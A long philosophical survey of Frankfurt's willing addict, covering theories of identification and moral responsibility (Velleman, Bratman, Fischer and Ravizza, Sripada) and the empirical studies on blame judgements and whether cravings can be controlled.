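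Taking the drug makes some sense to anyone who craves it, including the wanton and perhaps even the unwilling addict. So the desire to do what makes sense, which nobody can lose, does little to distinguish the three addicts. The desire to act for the best reasons distinguishes the willing addict from the unwilling one, but a person could be alienated from that desire, and we would then have to ask, as Watson does, why it should speak for him.

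Frankfurt's strongest reply to Velleman comes from his criticism of Kant, who located a person's autonomy in a rational will that is the same in everyone. Frankfurt complained that such a will has "no individuality whatsoever". The desire to act in accordance with reasons is similarly impersonal, since the willing and unwilling addicts both have it. They differ in their attitudes toward the craving, so Frankfurt could say that these attitudes make the craving the willing addict's own and not the unwilling addict's.

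Velleman answers that a person can govern himself without expressing what is distinctive about him. He describes someone who laughs when he thinks he is supposed to be amused and shows concern when others expect it. This person is inauthentic, but he controls himself too much rather than too little. If authenticity and self-government are different, Frankfurt may be right about what makes the craving the addict's own, and Velleman about what it takes for the addict to play a part in what he does. An endorsement that does no causal work could then make the craving authentically his, even though he plays no part in taking the drug.

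Hornsby raises a more radical objection in *Agency and Alienation*, one that would remove the need for any such motive. She rejects the causal theory from which Velleman started, and thinks we should look for agents in the world they inhabit rather than among the workings of their minds. If she is right, finding an extra cause inside the willing addict would not show that he, rather than his craving, was acting. But we could still ask whether his endorsement was among his reasons for taking the drug.

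### Bratman's policies

Michael Bratman wanted to explain identification using only decisions, plans and other states that a theory of action already needs. In *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (1996), he proposed that people identify with a desire when they decide to treat it as giving them a reason and do treat it that way when they deliberate, plan and act. In later essays he put more emphasis on policies. A policy is a general intention, such as to never answer work emails in bed, and a policy about a desire settles how that desire should count whenever the person deliberates.

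Bratman's *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) names three features of adult human beings: they reflect on their motives, they make plans, and they see themselves as lasting through time and carrying out long projects. His answer to Watson draws on all three. A woman with a policy of taking her desire to paint seriously might rent a studio in January, turn down extra work in March and still get up early to paint in June. Her policy connects these actions, and Bratman compares such connections with the psychological ties that, in theories descended from John Locke's, make someone the same person over time. The policy speaks for her because it helps to connect her life over time, which a passing urge does not do, however strong.

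Causation plays a role in Bratman's account that it does not play in the other two. A policy that never affected anything would not organize the agent's life over time, so it would have no authority to speak for him. But its effects can be spread over months, and many of them are on his planning. A willing addict might rent a flat near his dealer, keep his evenings free and refuse a job that involves drug tests because he has a policy of treating his craving as a reason. On a given evening, the craving may still move him to take the drug without any help from that policy.

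A completely inert endorsement therefore fails Bratman's test, because it is not a policy. But an endorsement that adds nothing to the craving can pass if it organises the rest of the addict's life. A standby endorsement can also be a policy even when it has no effect. Someone whose policy is to wear a seat belt still has that policy when she rides in a car that fastens the belt for her.

For a policy to be at work in an act, the desire has to lead to the act in the right way. Frankfurt's addict only wants his craving to be effective, and it could be effective by overpowering him. Bratman's policies favour a desire moving someone through reasoning that treats the object of the desire as a justification. An addict with such a policy would want to take the drug because he had treated his craving as a reason for taking it. If the craving bypassed his reasoning, he would get the drug, but not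 in the way his policy called for. An overdetermining endorsement could meet this condition if the addict's reasoning helped to move him to take the drug, even though the craving alone would have been enough.

The table sets out the different tests.

| What is at issue | Inert | Standby | Overdetermining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump: is the addict's will free? | No | No | No |
| Stump: is his endorsement a second-order volition? | No | No | Yes |
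| Velleman: does he play the agent's part in taking the drug? | No | No | Yes, if adding force is enough |
| Bratman: does he identify with the craving? | No, if it has no effect on any of his conduct | Yes, if it is a genuine policy | Yes, if it is a genuine policy |
| Bratman: is his policy at work in this act? | No | No | Yes, if it works through his reasoning |

A single act of drug-taking could not show that a policy was at work, because the same act might result from a policy, a whim or the craving alone. A conflict between the craving and something else the addict cares about would reveal more. His policy might be to give the craving a lot of weight, but less than his daughter's wedding. He will then stay sober for the wedding if the policy governs him, but not if the craving is irresistible.

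Frankfurt's addict is harder to test because he "would not have things any other way". He might put the craving ahead of everything, even weddings, and then no such conflict would make his policy and his craving favor different actions. His plans could still show that he has the policy, but not that it moves him on any given night.

Frankfurt's strongest reply to Bratman is that a person can identify with a desire that has no future. Consider a man who wholeheartedly tries opium for the first time on the last evening of his life. He has no policy about opium and no later conduct that a policy could organise, yet the desire seems to be his own. Bratman's 1996 proposal can handle this case, since the man could decide once to treat the desire as a reason. But that decision cannot get its authority from organising his conduct over time, so Bratman would need another account of why it speaks for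 him.

A policy can also outlast a person's support for it. A woman who grew up poor may still treat the lowest price as decisive whenever she shops, though she is now rich and finds this embarrassing. The policy has organised her spending for decades, but she would be glad to lose it. Bratman could say that it has become a mere habit, but he would then be relying on what she thinks of the policy as well as on how it organises her spending.

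## Is the willing addict responsible if his endorsement does nothing?

Even if taking the drug is the addict's own doing, he might still have an excuse for it. Since the late 1990s, philosophers writing about responsibility have mostly started from one of two ideas: that people are responsible for what they do when they have enough control over it, or that they are responsible when it expresses who they are. Most actions meet both conditions or neither, so it seldom matters which we use. It matters for the willing addict, because he can't control whether he takes the drug but takes it with delight.

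The idea of expression favours Frankfurt's verdict, but it leaves open whether an inert endorsement is enough. (Philosophers usually set aside addicts who knowingly got themselves addicted, because they may be responsible for that earlier choice.)

### Control over what produces the act

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the control view its best-known recent form in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argue that responsibility requires "guidance control", which is different from the guidance of bodily movements that Frankfurt described in 1978. Guidance control doesn't require that the person could have done otherwise, so they can agree with Frankfurt about Jones and Black. The process that actually leads to the act, which they call the mechanism, must respond to reasons and be the person's own, in the sense that he has taken responsibility for acting on it.

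To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we hold it fixed and imagine that the person had a sufficient reason to act differently. *Responsibility and Addiction* (Koepke 2022) discusses a version from Chandra Sripada, which requires the person to recognise the reason and act on it in a suitably broad range of such situations. Fischer and Ravizza's more lenient test requires an intelligible pattern in the reasons he would recognise, but he needs to act differently in only one of these situations. Jones passes because he acts on his ordinary deliberation, which would respond to a good reason not to act if Black did not intervene.

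Fischer and Ravizza hold that a match between endorsement and desire is not enough for responsibility, because the match could come from a process that has nothing to do with reasons. A neurologist could install in someone both a craving and a wish to be moved by it. The two would match, but the person would act on the craving however good his reasons for refusing. He would still be responsible under a theory that requires only a match.

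Fischer and Ravizza also hold that someone who acts on a literally irresistible urge lacks guidance control. So if the willing addict's craving is the mechanism that leads him to take the drug, he is not responsible for taking it, and an endorsement with no causal effect can't change this.

An overdetermining endorsement is harder to classify. If we test the craving and the addict's reasoning together, he takes the drug whatever reasons he has, but his reasoning tested alone may well respond to them. We can leave Black out when we test Jones because Black does nothing, but the craving is active, so we would need some other justification for leaving it out. Andy Taylor (2010) objects in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes* that the theory relies on spurious intuitions about mechanisms. The objection seems fair here, because the idea of "the process that leads to the act" doesn't settle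 whether an overdetermined act has one mechanism or two.

Taylor also objects that a sufficient reason to do otherwise may be another compulsion. An addict might drop his syringe only if a spider ran across it, because his phobia of spiders is as irresistible as his craving. He would act differently in that one situation, but this hardly shows that he controls his drug-taking.

### An addiction on the inside

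A control theorist might instead insist that responsible people can do otherwise, and deny that Frankfurt's examples show anything different. Michael Smith takes this view. Cohen and Handfield explain it in *Finking Frankfurt* (2007) with a case from *Hamlet*. Laertes is about to stab Hamlet. Claudius has put a device in Laertes' brain and will switch it on to force the stabbing if Laertes wavers. Laertes stabs Hamlet without wavering, so the device stays off.

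Smith treats an ability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. Suppose a sorcerer stands ready to harden a glass the instant anyone strikes it. The glass wouldn't break if someone struck it, but it is still fragile until someone does. Philosophers call the sorcerer a "fink". Claudius is a fink too, so Laertes keeps his ability to refrain while the device is off. His case therefore doesn't show that people can be responsible without such an ability.

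Cohen and Handfield reply that this defence fails for the willing addict, because her addiction is part of her. If a glass were made of a material that hardened when struck, we would say that it wasn't fragile, rather than that it was fragile but had built-in protection. Similarly, an addiction that would defeat any attempt to abstain removes the ability to abstain. Yet the willing addict seems as responsible as Laertes, so responsibility can't require the kind of ability Smith describes.

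Smith could answer that the addiction isn't part of the real person, but any psychological duplicate of the addict would have the same addiction, and Cohen and Handfield think that leaving out the addicted parts of her brain would beg the question. Leaving them out would also imply that the unwilling addict is able to abstain, which would make it hard to explain why he is blameless. It also doesn't help to say that the willing addict is responsible because she once chose to become addicted. She would still seem responsible if she had been born addicted, had always taken the drug by choice and had never noticed the addiction.

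Their own example gives them some further support. The device is already inside Laertes' head, and he is still able to refrain only because its operator is outside. By their reasoning, he would lose that ability if the device were built to switch itself on when he wavered. But if it never switched on, he would surely be no less responsible for the stabbing.

Their addict differs from Frankfurt's, however, because she takes the drug at regular intervals, before the craving that would force her to take it has been triggered. Her choice alone causes her to take it, and her addiction is only a backup, as in Frankfurt's case of the dormant addiction. Cohen and Handfield write that her choice "by itself, seems sufficient for her to be responsible". That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether an addict is responsible when his craving is active and his endorsement has no effect. Laertes would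 be like that addict if the device had gone off and was driving his arm, and he was pleased. Few people would hold Laertes responsible for the stabbing in that case.

Unlike the device in Laertes's case, the craving is the addict's own, but that is not enough to make him responsible. The unwilling addict's craving is just as much a part of him, and it doesn't make him responsible. If the willing addict is responsible, his attitude to the craving must be the reason.

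### Expressing what one cares about

Sripada thinks it does, and defends Frankfurt's verdicts on both addicts. The defence relies on a theory from Sripada's earlier *Self-expression* (2015), that people are responsible for actions that express what they care about.

Like Frankfurt in his later work, Sripada thinks that people who care about something want to go on wanting it. They also want it for its own sake and tend to think it good, and their moods depend on how it fares. A person's cares make up his deep self, whether or not he knows what they are.

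An action expresses a care if and only if the care exerts enough motivational influence in favour of the action during the psychological processes that produce it. Causing the action is not enough, as Sripada shows with the case of Jimmy, whose son has gone missing in Afghanistan. Jimmy worries so much that he gets a headache and takes an aspirin. His love for his son is a cause of his taking the aspirin, but it doesn't motivate him to take it, so the action doesn't express his love.

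On Sripada's theory, an addict's act does not express a care that was inert when he took the drug. Cares can be inert on this theory, because Sripada defines them by what they dispose people to do and allows that something may block these dispositions. The act also does not express a care that was only on standby, since everything that matters for expression must be "fully present and realized in the actual sequence".

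It is less clear how much influence a care must have. One care might be able to make the craving effective without the addiction, while another only adds a little to the addiction's influence. If a care must be able to produce the act alone, only the first counts, but if it only has to be a real influence, both do. The second standard seems better, because people often act from several motives that are each too weak to move them alone, and we don't usually say that such actions express none of those motives.

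A care also differs from a second-order volition. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* points out that recent theories of this kind, including Sripada's, do not require endorsement or identification. A man's love of getting high might help move him to take the drug even if his wish to be moved by his craving adds nothing. Sripada would hold him responsible because that love contributes. The theory therefore supports Frankfurt's verdict that the willing addict is responsible, but not his explanation, which relied on the wish.

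In the 2017 paper, Sripada describes how the willing addict's mind works. Actions can come from practical reasoning or from spontaneous desires, and people have a limited capacity to resist the latter. A desire is irresistible if it is too strong for this capacity. The addict's reasoning is in good order, and it tells him that drugs matter more than family, friends or satisfying work. As Koepke presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

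1. Neither addict has any control over whether he takes the drug.
2. The unwilling addict is not responsible for taking it, but the willing addict is.
3. The willing addict's spontaneous desire is sufficient by itself to make him take the drug.
4. His practical reasoning, which reflects what he cares about, also contributes by strengthening that desire.
5. His action therefore expresses his self, which explains why he is responsible although he has no control.

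Step 4 corresponds to Frankfurt's claim that the craving is effective partly because the addict wants it to be. Sripada improves on Frankfurt by saying how the addict's reasoning might contribute, but still stipulates that it does. A thought experiment can include such a stipulation, but the argument then shows at most that an addict whose reasoning contributes is responsible. It gives no reason to blame an addict whose reasoning does not contribute.

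Sripada also offers a version of the case in which the addict loves drugs so much that he has never tried to resist them, and so doesn't know that he can't. He is doing what he deep down wants to do, so why should it matter that he couldn't do otherwise? This is a good question, but some of its force comes from our assumption that he takes drugs because he loves them. If we learned that his love had no influence on him, and that his craving would have led him to take drugs in just the same way without it, his inability to do otherwise would seem much more relevant.

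### Koepke's doubts about the verdicts

Koepke, who defends a control theory, doubts that our reactions to the two addicts tell us much about expression. Taking a drug is not obviously wrong, so it is unclear what we are blaming anyone for. We may picture the willing addict as a reckless hedonist who neglects other people, and the unwilling addict as someone who deserves credit for struggling. Our different reactions might then come from what we imagine the two men doing rather than from their attitudes to the craving.

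Sripada tries to answer this worry with the example of a man who has an irresistible desire to watch exploitative pornography and endorses that desire out of self-love and a taste for dominance. He seems clearly blameworthy. But Koepke notes that an unwilling man with the same irresistible desire would not so clearly deserve a full excuse, which suggests that we are partly reacting to how bad the conduct is.

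For a fairer comparison, Koepke has both addicts commit the same wrong, taken from the real case of a man named Carr, who left his infant children in a car in freezing weather while he used cocaine. In Koepke's version, the unwilling addict does this although he values his children's safety more than the drug, and the willing addict does it because he values the drug more. It is then no longer obvious that the willing addict deserves full blame and the unwilling addict none. When Koepke presented these cases to a university seminar in 2021, many students agreed with Sripada's verdicts, but many others blamed both men or neither.

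We may also find it hard to believe that the willing addict has no control at all. Sripada means that he cannot overpower his desire when it arises. But people rarely control themselves by willpower alone. Someone who wants to get up early puts the alarm clock across the room, and a drinker can avoid the shop or ask a friend to take the beer away. Koepke therefore thinks of self-control as a set of tools. Readers who blame the willing addict may be assuming that he had some of these tools and did not bother to use them. On a control theory, he would then be responsible even if his endorsement did nothing.

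The addict's endorsement may also be unreliable, because addiction can distort how a person thinks about drugs. Koepke describes Patrick Griffin, who had overdosed 30 times by age 34 and called drugs his "cure". Griffin looks willing because he had mostly refused to stop, but he had little relief between doses to think about anything except the next one. If people in his condition can't properly weigh the reasons against drug use, their approval is poor evidence that they are fully responsible, and on Koepke's view they deserve some excuse.

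These doubts weaken the argument from intuition more than the theory it supports. Sripada can stipulate that the addict's judgement is sound and that he has no tools of any kind, and still say that the addict is responsible, though we may be less confident about so strange a person. In practice, the control theory has its own difficulty with evidence. Burdman (2024), in *Two Problems About Moral Responsibility in the Context of Addiction*, holds that anyone who blames an addict must judge how far he had certain capacities when he acted, and that the available evidence often seems not to settle this.

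### People who relapse while trying to recover

McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, accepts that Sripada's theory may be right about Frankfurt's two imaginary addicts, but argues that it is wrong about real addicts. Many people who seek treatment relapse repeatedly, sometimes over several years. They want to recover, yet many still love the high for its own sake and feel loss at the thought of giving it up. McConnell quotes one who says "I love using" and dislikes only what comes with it, and another who calls two years on heroin among the best of their life.

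People who relapse seem to care about getting high in Sripada's sense. They also care about other things, but Sripada holds that a self can contain conflicting cares and that an action need express only one of them for the person to be responsible. On this view, a woman who loves her husband but flirts with a colleague out of vanity is responsible for flirting, even though most of what she cares about opposes it. By the same reasoning, people who relapse would be responsible for acting on a flawed care. McConnell finds this counterintuitive, given how miserable their lives appear to be.

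McConnell suggests three possible solutions. First, Sripada could say that cares for addictive drugs are partly inauthentic, at least if the drugs produce them through abnormal surges of dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation. Second, responsibility could come in degrees, so that people are less to blame for acting on a care that most of their other cares oppose. Third, a care might belong less fully to the self if it comes and goes, as it may when someone longs for the drug on some days and sees nothing good in it on others.

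The appeal to degrees is the most promising of these because it keeps the willing addict fully responsible while giving people who relapse a partial excuse. The appeal to inauthentic cares is riskier for Frankfurt because the willing addict's love of the drug might have come from the same surges of dopamine.

Another reply uses Sripada's own condition on expression. The people whom McConnell quotes love drugs, but this doesn't show that their love motivated any particular relapse. A woman might love the high and also have a craving strong enough to make her use without any help from that love. If her love contributed nothing to a relapse, the relapse didn't express it, and on Sripada's theory she isn't responsible for it. This would excuse some relapses but not others, which seems right. However, anyone who accepts this reply must also excuse a willing addict whose love of the drug contributed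 nothing to his taking it. His lack of regret doesn't make him responsible, since it came too late to have motivated the act.

### Adding a causal condition to a mesh theory

The simplest way to deal with inert endorsements is to revise the mesh theory so that a person is responsible if his attitudes fit his conduct and also cause it in the right way. An addict who values his heroin habit, but whose values don't affect whether he takes heroin, would not be responsible on this ground. He might still be responsible on another, for instance if he could and should have controlled himself. The revised theory is therefore compatible with a control theory, as long as each describes just one of the ways a person can be responsible.

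Some philosophers read Frankfurt's 1971 essay as saying that the willing addict is responsible because he has the right second-order volition, even if it does nothing. That reading fits his 2004 lectures better. In the 1971 essay, Frankfurt based his conclusion about responsibility on the claim that the addict's will is overdetermined by his addiction and his volition, which would be false if the volition did nothing.

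On Greenspan's thinner reading of acting freely, the willing addict's volition would be irrelevant to his responsibility, whether or not it had any effect. But this reading makes it hard to explain why Frankfurt denied that the unwilling addict takes the drug of his own free will, since that addict also acts on the desire that is his will.

A causal condition also has to specify how the endorsement must cause the action, because an endorsement can help to produce an action without making the person responsible for it. Gorman discusses Bratman's case of an addict who knows that his craving will soon overpower him and finds resisting it extremely painful, so he decides to give in and get it over with. His endorsement of acting on the craving does move him, but only because he wants to be rid of the craving. Gorman compares him to people with Tourette syndrome, many of whom experience their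 tics as voluntary responses to an unbearable pressure. It would be strange if an addict became responsible just by realizing that he would give in eventually and sparing himself some pain. The willing addict is different because he wants the drug itself.

Taylor looks instead at how people would react if they knew what had moved them. Samantha walks past a man in distress because someone has told her that she is late for a talk. She would be shocked to learn that this was why she didn't stop, and would not identify with what she did. Taylor calls such a cause "subverting" and holds that it removes direct responsibility. The willing addict would probably not be troubled to learn that his craving had moved him without any help from his endorsement. He might be as delighted as before. He would then have no excuse under Taylor's test, but passing it would not show that he is responsible, because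 it is only a necessary condition.

### Two addicts who differ only in what their endorsement does

Owen and Rhys are hypothetical willing addicts with the same irresistible craving and the same sound judgement. Neither chose to become addicted, and each is delighted to be moved by the craving. Owen's delight strengthens his craving, and would have made it effective even if the addiction had been much weaker. Rhys's delight has no effect on his craving and never could. Both buy the drug with money they had promised to their children, so each has done something wrong.

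| View | Owen, whose endorsement contributes | Rhys, whose endorsement is inert |
|---|---|---|
| A mesh theory that requires only fit | Responsible | Responsible |
| Fischer and Ravizza, if we test the whole process | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| Koepke | Depends on his capacities | The same verdict as Owen |
| Sripada | Responsible, if his delight is part of a care | Not responsible, unless some other care helped to move him |
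| A mesh theory with a causal condition | Responsible | Not responsible on this ground |
| Frankfurt in 1971 | May be responsible | The argument for responsibility fails |

Gorman's account is hard to place in the table because its two formulations seem to imply different verdicts on Rhys. The full statement requires that the states that produced the action, together with the rest of his psychology, make it sufficiently likely that he would approve. Rhys meets this requirement because the rest of his psychology includes his delight. But Gorman also says that whatever makes a person approve must play some role in bringing about what he does. Rhys meets this second requirement if the addiction produced both his craving and his delight, but not if the delight has entirely separate sources, such as the novels he read as a student.

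The arguments that distinguish the two men all depend on what actually moved them. Sartorio's theory that freedom depends on actual causes would also support distinguishing them, though both men might be too insensitive to reasons to be free on that theory. Arguments about control do not distinguish them, because each would have taken the drug whatever he thought of it. Cohen and Handfield's argument does not either, because it concerns an addict who acts by choice before her craving has taken effect.

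Blaming someone for an attitude is different from blaming him for an action. This matters for Owen and Rhys, who are equally pleased to have broken their promises and so seem to deserve equal blame if blame is a response to what someone is like. Suppose the owner of a factory orders her staff to dump waste in a river. One director issues the same order, which would have been enough without the owner's, and another hears about it and is glad. The two directors may be equally callous, but only the first helped to pollute the river. We can likewise blame Rhys for being glad that he spent the money, without blaming him for spending it.

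A defender of Frankfurt's later views could object that the glad director had nothing to do with the owner's order, whereas Rhys has made the craving his own, so when it moves him, he is moved by something of his. This is the best case for holding Rhys responsible, and it depends on how far owning a desire can make someone responsible when the ownership has no causal influence. A woman who adopts a dog becomes answerable if it bites someone, although adopting it didn't make it bite. But we hold her answerable largely because she can train the dog or keep it on a lead. If she could do neither, and the dog would have bitten the same person whoever owned it, her fondness for it would be a poor reason to blame her.

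## Studies of people: judgements of blame and the control of cravings

Much of the case for blaming Owen and excusing Rhys depends on what seems right when we imagine them. Psychologists can test whether other people share these reactions, and whether real people's wishes about their cravings affect those cravings. These are separate inquiries, because we can't learn how an addict's mind works from a survey about blame, or whom to blame from a measurement of craving.

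### A man ordered to kill his wife's lover

Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, tested Frankfurt's idea with a story about a hijacking. Bill is on holiday with his wife and another couple when he discovers that she is having an affair with his friend Frank. On the flight home, hijackers hand Bill a pistol with one bullet and order him to shoot Frank in the head, and he does.

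The researchers varied Bill's attitude. Some readers learned that he had already decided to kill Frank, wanted to do it, and felt no reluctance when the order came. Others learned that he had decided to forgive the couple and that the order appalled him. The researchers also varied how much choice he had. In the high-constraint version, Bill faces eight hijackers, four machine guns point at him, and he, Frank and ten other passengers will die if he refuses. In the moderate version, he faces only three hijackers, troops have surrounded the plane, and he thinks he might be able to shoot a hijacker instead.

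In the first experiment, 72 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz each read one of the four versions. They rated their agreement with the statement "Bill is responsible for Frank's death" on a seven-point scale. They held Bill more responsible when he wanted to kill Frank and when he was freer to refuse, and both differences were statistically significant.

Some philosophers objected that a man facing machine guns can still refuse. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 48 students at the same university, and added a version in which the hijackers inject Bill with a "compliance drug". The hijackers test the drug by ordering Bill to slap himself, and he is amazed to see his hand obey. When he shoots Frank, the gun seems to move by itself and he feels like a puppet. The researchers asked students to assume that nobody could resist the drug. Bill's attitude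 again affected the ratings.

In a third experiment, 48 Princeton students read the stories without the passages about Bill's attitude and rated how free he was to do otherwise. They also read a version in which he buys a gun and murders Frank with no hijackers involved. The table gives the average ratings from all three experiments.

| Average rating, out of 7 | No constraint | Moderate | High | Compliance drug |
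|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill's responsibility, if he wants to kill Frank | 6.44 (attitude not varied) | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Bill's responsibility, if he does not | – | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |
| Bill's freedom to do otherwise | 6.63 | 5.21 | 3.08 | 1.98 |

Wanting to kill Frank raised Bill's responsibility rating by 1 to 1.7 points at every level of constraint, but it did not remove his excuse. Bill got about the same rating when he was drugged and wanted Frank dead as when he was horrified and forced at gunpoint to shoot him.

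The drug version is the closest to the willing addict, but it provides only weak evidence. The 48 students were split among six versions, so only about eight read each one, and the significant effect of Bill's attitude was an average over all three levels of constraint. The researchers also noticed that some people seem unwilling to use the bottom of the scale, which may be why Bill scored 2.25 even when the drug controlled him and he was horrified.

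### What was Bill's wish doing?

Woolfolk and colleagues conclude that judgements of responsibility depend partly on "extra-causal factors" such as what a person wants to happen. That follows only if readers thought Bill's wish had no part in causing the shooting. In the version where Bill is held at gunpoint, readers could easily have supposed that he shot Frank because he wanted to, like the threatened Jones who acts on his own earlier decision. This is harder to suppose in the version where Bill is drugged, but readers may still have assumed that his eagerness to kill added to the drug's effect.

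The experiments varied whether Bill had the wish, but readers had to guess whether it contributed to the shooting. The results therefore cannot show whether people would treat Owen and Rhys differently.

Bill also differs from the willing addict in what he endorses. He wants Frank dead, but the story doesn't suggest that he wants a drug to control his arm. This makes him more like the clerk who wanted his employer ruined. The researchers counted wanting and approving of an act as identifying with it, and left the connection with second-order desires for future research.

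The researchers suggest that some readers may have held Bill responsible for privately wanting the outcome, a desire he did control, rather than for the shooting itself. In the first experiment, the responsibility ratings correlated strongly (0.78) with a scale that included whether Bill should feel guilty and whether his act was wrong. A student who thought Bill was a bad person might have given him a high score on everything.

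A better test would keep Bill drugged and eager in every version and change only the effect of his eagerness. In one version, his wish sends a signal to his finger that would have fired the gun even without the drug. In another, the drug has cut every connection between his wishes and his muscles. If people gave Bill the same rating in both versions, their judgements would fit a mesh theory that requires only agreement between attitude and action. A much lower rating in the second version would suggest that people expect the attitude to play some causal role.

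Even a clear result would not settle who is responsible, because most people could be mistaken or blaming the man for his wish. But it could undermine a philosopher who defends a view as common sense. Existing results already undermine the claim that ordinary people excuse anyone who could not have done otherwise. *Frankfurt and the folk* (2011) also reports two studies of Frankfurt-style cases in which people's judgements counted against two principles that require alternatives for responsibility.

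### Why drugs make poor test cases

People already have opinions about addiction, which could influence their answers if they were asked directly about a willing addict. Vonasch et al. (2017), in *Ordinary people associate addiction with loss of free will*, worry that the popular picture of addiction as a brain disease may persuade addicts that they cannot control themselves. Someone who accepts that picture may assume that an addict's delight in his craving is just another symptom.

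People's opinions of drugs may matter too. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) argues that judgements about a person's "true self" depend on whether a desire seems good, not on whether the person endorses it. In his first case, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people think that her craving is not part of her true self. In the reversed case, Sandra has a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it and fit in with her friends. People tend to say that this aversion is part of her true self, which they should not say if they are going by what she endorses.

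In a third case, neither desire seems especially good or bad. Sandra is a student who keeps being drawn to one subject but believes on reflection that she should study another. According to Knobe, most people see the unreflective pull as more truly hers. This counts against the view that Frankfurt was describing how people ordinarily decide which desires are a person's own.

Research on addiction and personal identity fits this pattern. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* reports experiments with 3,620 participants. In the first, Americans judged that someone who had become addicted to drugs was closer to "a completely different person" than to the same person as before. The later experiments traced this judgement mainly to a belief that the person's moral character had got worse and that he had departed from a good true self.

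These findings are about the true self and personal identity, so they do not directly show whom people would blame. But they suggest that the contrast between the willing and unwilling addicts is a risky source of evidence. We may think that the unwilling addict's craving is foreign to him because we disapprove of heroin, and would have thought so whatever he felt about it. To isolate the effect of endorsement, an experimenter could use an irresistible urge that nobody disapproves of, such as an urge to hum.

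### Do cravings respond to wishes?

The psychologist Gene Heyman has used Frankfurt's account to guide his study of real addicts. In his adaptation, one way for an addict to have free will is to disapprove of preferring drugs to other things, and then regulate her desire for drugs so that it no longer comes first. Heyman therefore looked for evidence that smokers and heroin users can regulate their cravings, and found it in two older studies.

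In 1997, Saul Shiffman and colleagues published a study of 240 smokers who wanted to quit and had chosen a date. Several times a day, the smokers recorded their urge to smoke in an electronic diary. The average urge was fairly high before the quitting date, dropped on the day itself and kept falling while they abstained. Most of the smokers eventually relapsed. Their urges had been much like those of the people who held out, except that they were stronger on the morning of the relapse than on previous mornings.

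Heyman thinks craving depends on whether the drug seems available. Looking forward to a cigarette is pleasant if you are about to have one and frustrating if you are not, so people crave less once they have ruled smoking out. But smokers decide for themselves whether to buy cigarettes, which makes it hard to separate the effect of availability from everything else that changes when they quit.

A 1976 experiment by Mirin and colleagues avoids this problem, but it included only six heroin users, all on a locked ward at McLean Hospital. On some days the patients could inject a dose of their choosing, as long as at least two hours had passed since the last one. On other days they got no heroin, or got it with another drug that blocked its effects. They craved heroin most on the days when they could have it, less when its effects were blocked, and least on the days without any drug. Heyman concludes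 that heroin users can regulate their cravings and could pass Frankfurt's test "if called upon".

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The hospital changed the patients' access to heroin, not their attitudes to craving it, and Heyman acknowledges that we don't know whether they had any second-order desires. A diner's appetite may fade when she hears that the restaurant is shut, whether or not she wants to be hungry. The patients' cravings could have faded in the same way, without any of them trying to change what they wanted.

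The smokers are slightly better evidence because we know they wanted to quit. But they already wanted to quit in the days before the chosen date, when their urges were still high, so the wish alone had not been enough to weaken the urge. Their resolve may have grown stronger on the day, or the urge may have fallen simply because they no longer expected to smoke.

Approving of a craving may also do little to strengthen it. *The Addict in Us all* argues that addictive desires come from a system that evolved to create desires for food and other things independently of what a person thinks is good. If so, a willing addict's craving might be just as strong if he disapproved of it. He could still strengthen it indirectly. Cox et al. (2017) describe automatic reactions to things associated with a drug, so an addict who approves of his craving might keep a pipe on the mantelpiece to stir it up. His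 endorsement would then be one of the causes of tonight's craving, through his earlier decision to put the pipe there.

To find out whether approval itself affects craving, an experimenter would have to change people's attitudes while keeping their access to the drug fixed. For example, she could randomly assign half of a group of smokers to a month of exercises meant to make them dislike their urges, while everyone went on smoking as usual. If the exercises changed the smokers' attitudes but not the strength of their urges, their earlier approval had probably not been strengthening the urges, though it might have done so if the urges had begun to fade.

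For those smokers, such a result would count against Frankfurt's 1971 claim about why the craving is effective, but not against his 2004 view, which requires only agreement. If their urges did change, that would show that approval can strengthen a craving, but not that a person must strengthen a craving to act on it freely.

### Are cravings irresistible?

Few real cravings seem as powerful as the one Frankfurt imagined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* points out that addicts avoid using drugs when a police officer is standing next to them, and often turn drugs down for modest rewards. Many stay sober for days or weeks when they try to quit. When studies asked people to rate their desires for drugs, they usually gave moderate ratings and almost never the highest.

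*Addictive actions* (Henden 2013) describes a treatment programme that Heyman had cited. Cocaine addicts received counselling and earned vouchers for things like cinema tickets and sports equipment if their urine tests were free of drugs. The vouchers grew in value with each week of abstinence and dropped to the minimum after a positive test. These patients were abstinent significantly more often than two comparison groups, one of which received vouchers whether or not its members had taken cocaine. In a later study, the drug-free proportion of voucher patients rose from 60 to almost 80 per cent over the year after the vouchers stopped.

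Large surveys show a similar pattern over longer periods. Heyman pooled three national surveys in the United States, which included about 2,700 people who had at some time been dependent on an illegal drug. Most had not met the criteria for dependence in at least the past year. About half of those who had been dependent on cocaine were dependent for four years or less, though a tenth were for 15 years or more. Most people who become dependent never seek treatment, so many of them must have stopped without it.

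None of this proves that every craving is resistible. Henden defines an irresistible desire as one that a person is unable to resist acting on at a particular time and in the circumstances they are then in. A compulsive hand-washer might resist washing if someone threatened to kill her child, but still be unable to resist on an ordinary afternoon. Likewise, a man who refuses cocaine for a voucher on Monday may have been unable to refuse it on Sunday, when nobody was offering him a voucher.

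A reward might also give people self-control that they would otherwise lack. *Craving and Control* (2023) argues that tests of self-control must allow for such effects, which makes experiments on the ability to resist hard to carry out. Similarly, nobody could learn how fragile a glass normally is by striking it while the sorcerer stood ready to harden it.

Responding to rewards also doesn't show that addicts have full control. In a reply to Heyman, *Addiction* notes that psychological therapy depends on patients being able to influence their symptoms, yet nobody concludes that these patients have no disorder. Henden thinks that addiction is compulsive because the *habit* is extremely difficult to break, even though the addict could refrain from each act that makes it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people commonly quit and relapse several times, and put up with burdensome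 treatments to stay sober, which would be strange if they were simply choosing to take drugs. Sripada, who described the willing addict's desire as irresistible in the 2017 paper, has since suggested that real addicts mostly struggle with distorted impressions, such as the impression that they could not cope without the drug.

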